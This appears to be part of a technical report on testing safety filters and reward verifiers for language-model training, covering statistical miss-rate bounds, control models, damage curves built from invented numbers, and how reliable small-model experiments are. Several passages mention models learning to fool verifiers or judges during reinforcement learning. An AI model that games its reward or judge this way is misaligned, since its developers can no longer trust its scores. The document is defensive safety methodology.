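Suppose a crawl of a million documents contains 10,000 dangerous ones, and the team wants its filter to leave fewer than 10. The miss rate then has to be below 0.1%. To test this, the team collects n documents that it knows to be dangerous and runs the classifier on them. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

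(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 documents with no misses, the miss rate could still be 1%, which would leave 100 dangerous documents in the crawl. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 documents with no misses.

At a base rate of 1%, finding 3,000 dangerous documents by random sampling means labelling about 300,000 documents, which takes 5,000 hours at a minute each. If only one document in 10,000 is dangerous, it means labelling 30 million. Sampling from the documents the filter kept doesn't reduce the work. If ten dangerous documents remain among roughly 990,000, the rate is one in 99,000, and ruling out that rate also takes about 300,000 labels.

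The test is also very hard to pass. A classifier that misses 0.1% of targets has a 5% chance of catching all 3,000. To have a 90% chance, a classifier would need a miss rate of about 0.0035%, which would leave less than one dangerous document, on average, in the whole crawl. A single miss among the 3,000 raises the upper bound on the miss rate to 0.16%, or 16 documents.

Each shortcut for collecting targets weakens the guarantee. Over-sampling suspicious documents, as Reflection did, is efficient for finding misses just below the threshold, but much less so for finding those that the classifier confidently rates as harmless. Collecting targets by keyword, or having a language model write them, quickly produces thousands, but the bound then covers only documents of that kind. A bound for the whole crawl doesn't cover each part of it, so a team that wants the same assurance in ten languages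 needs 3,000 targets in each.

The reference labels may be wrong too. If the labeller and the classifier overlook the same dangerous documents, those documents never count as misses. A second labeller helps only if it makes different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

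Sampling can therefore seldom show that a filter has removed almost all the dangerous text. A team should assume that some will remain and test what a model learns from it.

### Training small models with controls

The team now applies each remaining classifier to the data and trains a small model on the result. To interpret the outcome, it needs at least three control models: one trained on unfiltered data, one on data with the same amount of text removed at random, and one on data filtered by a simple keyword rule. Invented results for a weapons filter show what each control adds.

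| Training data | Weapons test | Chemistry test |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 40% | 60% |
| Random removal of the same amount | 39% | 59% |
| Keyword rule | 31% | 55% |
| Classifier | 30% | 59% |

Without controls, the team would know only that the filtered model scored 30%. Comparing it with the unfiltered model shows that filtering lowered the weapons score by ten points, and the random-removal control shows that only one of those points came from losing text. The keyword rule lowers the weapons score nearly as much as the classifier but does more damage to chemistry knowledge. In this example, that difference in chemistry is the main reason to use the classifier.

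For a reward, the corresponding controls are random rewards, which were enough to improve some Qwen models, and rewards for the right format alone.

Each comparison also needs several runs. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found, in a large set of training runs, that accuracy could vary between repeated runs with a standard deviation of up to two points. With that much variation and three runs per filter, the difference between two filters has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so one filter would have to score more than three points higher before the team could be reasonably sure it was better.

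### Reading a required accuracy from a damage curve

A damage curve shows how the trained model gets worse as the classifier makes more errors. To draw one, the team takes its best classifier, adds errors on purpose at several levels, and trains a model at each level. For a filter, the simplest way to add misses is to put back a random share of the documents it removed. These numbers are again invented:

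| Share of removed documents put back | Score on the weapons test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 1% | 27% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 100% (no filter) | 41% |

If the limit is 30%, the team can put back about 4% of the removed documents. If the classifier's recall is 95%, it already misses 5% of the targets, and putting back 4% of those it caught adds another 3.8%. The training data can therefore contain about 8.8% of the targets, so the required recall is about 91%. Near that point, the score rises by about one point for every percentage point put back, so a chance variation of two points in the score would move the required recall by about two points.

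The team should plot the effect of false alarms separately, by removing extra good documents and measuring performance on neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford flipped the classifier's decisions in both directions at once, which quickly tests overall sensitivity but can't separate the effect of false alarms from that of misses. The team should also repeat the test with systematic misses, for example by putting back the same number of documents from a single language or topic. If the score rises much faster than with random misses, an overall recall target isn't enough and the team needs a target for each group.

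The same method works for labellers if the team adds wrong labels, both at random and between classes that are easy to confuse. It is less reliable for rewards because a model can't learn to trigger random errors, so a curve based on them will probably make a verifier look safer than it is.

A damage curve can't show directly what a better classifier would achieve, because it starts from the errors that the best available classifier already makes. If even that classifier fails to meet the limit, the team has to extrapolate. Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown roughly followed a power law in the error rate, which is a straight line on log-log axes. If halving the error rate quadrupled the slowdown, for instance, a team could extend the line and expect the next halving to quadruple it again. But they measured error against imperfect labels, so part of the classifier's measured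 error rate may come from mistakes in the labels, which would make an extrapolation towards zero misleading.

The curve also depends on the size of the model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto added documents with shuffled words to a pool of ordinary web text, in amounts up to eight times the pool's size. Every amount made a 15-million-parameter model worse, but all except the largest made a 330-million-parameter model slightly better, given enough training. Tests on a small model can therefore overstate the damage from junk, though they can also miss the damage from rare facts, as with the invented biographies. The team should draw the curve at three or more model sizes and check which way it moves.

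### How well small runs rank datasets

All of this assumes that results from small models carry over to large ones. The most direct evidence comes from *DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues), which trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Several of the collections differed only in the quality classifier or its threshold. When two collections were compared, the one that gave the better 150-million-parameter model also gave the better billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the smaller model takes only about 2% of the computation needed for the larger one.

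That result is useful, but one wrong choice in five is a lot for a safety decision. The errors are probably concentrated among collections of similar quality, which are the ones a team will be comparing at this stage. None of eight methods that fit a trend through several small sizes beat ranking the collections at one size. Predictability varied widely between tests. Results on ARC-Easy were predictable with roughly a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, while results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly predictable at all.

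Wang and colleagues object that such comparisons use the same training settings for every dataset, although a developer would tune the settings to the data before a large run. They compared 23 datasets and tuned the larger models for each one. When the small models were trained with an ordinary learning rate, their rankings of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with a larger model's rankings. With a learning rate below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92.

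Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate η, which changes the loss on test text by approximately

−η × (alignment) + η² × (curvature)

Alignment measures how far the training data pushes the model in a direction that lowers its loss on the test text, and curvature measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1 and a curvature of 3, and dataset B has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature of 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0097 and B by 0.0079, so A looks better. At 0.2, A lowers it by 0.08 and B by 0.12, so B looks better. When the learning rate is tiny, the change in loss depends mainly on alignment, which tends to rank datasets in the same order at different model sizes.

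This fix for ranking general-purpose datasets takes little compute. It is less clearly suited to safety filters, because a model trained with tiny steps may learn too little from rare documents to show their potential effect. The largest models in the study also had only a billion parameters.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give more reason for caution in *Small-Scale Experiments*, which found that small models are unusually sensitive to their training settings. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result among models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried 4 settings at each size, they could see no trend across sizes, and they needed 256 to estimate the trend accurately. That many runs are practical because a single run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million. But they recommend using small models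 this way only to compare model designs on fixed data. When the data changes, two models with the same loss may have different abilities, and they conclude that small experiments then have "limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes".

Rankings can also reverse. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best as compute increased. A 15-million-parameter model trained on it showed no sign of catching up with four of the five filtered versions, but models with 330 million or more parameters overtook all five after enough passes through the data. A strict filter may also force a developer to repeat the remaining text, and the best number of repetitions changes with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating a Wikipedia-based dataset 36 times worked better than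 24 times for a 35-million-parameter model, but worse for an 80-million-parameter model.

Later training may change the order again. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine data mixtures and then finetuned them to follow instructions. Across 20 benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy before and after finetuning averaged 0.49 at 240 million parameters and 0.59 at a billion. For the smaller models, the correlation was negative on two benchmarks, although with nine mixtures that could easily be chance. If users will only see the finetuned version, a team should therefore finetune its small models before comparing them.

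Small runs seem good enough to reject a filter that does clearly worse than its controls, but they are poor evidence for choosing between two candidates with similar results. To make that choice, the team should train at two or three sizes and check that the candidates rank in the same order at each.

### Dangerous abilities that small models cannot show

A small model can't design a pathogen with or without data filtering, so testing that ability directly would show no difference between filters. Rathi and Radford had this problem even with medicine, where their smaller models were too weak for exams to reveal any effect of filtering. Models with 1.8 billion parameters also did poorly when trained on ordinary web text, so the team used educational pages instead.

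One remedy is to measure the probability a model gives to the right answer, which can rise long before the model gets the answer right. *DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues) found that small models' scores on two programming tests were almost useless for ranking datasets, but using the probability of the correct program ranked about 80% of pairs of datasets correctly. The change didn't help on two maths tests, so it doesn't work for every ability.

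In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have a model read an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each step, giving extra weight to informative places such as rare words. With models of 4 to 90 million parameters, this method ranked the *DataDecide* collections as well as ordinary benchmark scores did with about 10,000 times as much compute. A safety team could apply it to expert solutions in a hazardous subject, but the researchers tested it only on ordinary subjects.

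The other remedy is to use a stand-in subject that small models can learn, such as medicine, Spanish or viral proteins. The stand-in should match the dangerous subject in the ways that affect filtering, which are how rare it is, how much it overlaps with a subject worth keeping, and how widely it is scattered through other documents. Medicine matches fairly well on the last two, but it is far more common on the web than instructions for weapons. Spanish is much too easy to separate from English. Results that agree across several stand-ins are more convincing than a strong result on one.

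Neither remedy covers an ability that appears only in large models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, even though filtering became more effective as models grew in their experiments. A team should therefore set a higher recall target than the one it derives from the small models' damage curve. It will have to judge how much higher, because no small experiment can measure that.

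### Re-checking the classifier during training

A filter needs a new check whenever the data changes, such as when the developer adds a language or text written by another model. A classifier used as a reward needs checks throughout training. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that accepted nearly correct answers had a false-positive rate close to 100% by about step 50. Checks only at the start and end of training would not have shown when this happened.

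In practice, the team can sample answers at regular intervals and have a more trustworthy judge mark them. Most of the sample should be answers that the verifier accepted, because training reinforces those. If the judge finds no errors in 100 accepted answers, the earlier bound implies that the true share of errors among accepted answers is probably below 3%. The team should decide in advance how far the verifier's rewards may differ from the judge's marks, and stop training if the difference exceeds that limit.

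Checks should measure accuracy on difficult problems separately. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without a reference answer, wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. That study didn't involve training against the verifier, and Gupta and Joshi note that direct evidence from reinforcement learning is still limited. The trusted judge should also be a different kind of system from the verifier, because a model that learns to fool one language model may fool others.

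### Testing the final model

The full-scale model needs the same tests as the small ones, judged against the limits the team set at the beginning. The team can also run direct tests of dangerous ability that the small models were too weak for. If the team has drawn its damage curves at several model sizes, it can compare the final result with the prediction to learn how far to trust the curves next time.

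A developer that releases a model's weights should also measure how quickly further training restores the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford finetuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. A model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to recover as one whose medical knowledge they had tried to remove after pretraining. The second model had looked considerably worse at medicine before finetuning, so a test without finetuning would have made the weaker protection look stronger.

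### What to report

Published results on verifiers are hard to compare because studies often leave out details that affect the errors. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol. The table summarises it and gives reasons drawn from their survey.

| Subject | What to report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Version, settings, how it extracts answers, and the grader used for the final test | Two configurations of one maths checker disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent answers |
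| Errors | False-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training; results of deliberate attacks | Errors change as the model changes |
| Training | Rewards from a trusted judge beside the training reward; final and best results; variation between runs | The best result can hide a later collapse |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; random and format-only rewards; tests newer than the model | Some models improve with random rewards |
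| Rewards without reference answers | Accuracy of the rewards as well as of the labels behind them | In one study, 37% of the labels were right but 92% of the rewards were |
| Data | Checks of the reference answers; the verifier's decisions and code | Reference answers are sometimes wrong |

The labels in the fifth row came from majority votes among a model's own answers. When the majority answer was wrong, other wrong answers rarely matched it, so most wrong answers still correctly received no reward.

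A report on a filter should similarly give the base rate, the threshold, the share of data removed, and recall with upper and lower bounds for each important group. It should also explain how the team found its test targets, since that determines what the recall figure covers. Finally, it should compare the model trained on the filtered data with models trained after no filtering, random removal and filtering by a keyword rule.

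Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI and Google among others. Outsiders can't judge a filter just from knowing that a developer uses one, because its recall could be 60% or 99%. Chen and colleagues' account of Anthropic's experiments is more useful, since it gives both the classifiers' scores and the trained models' results. Developers have a reason to withhold details such as exact word lists, which could help someone write text that passes the filter. That reason doesn't apply to recall, the share of data removed or the results of the controls.
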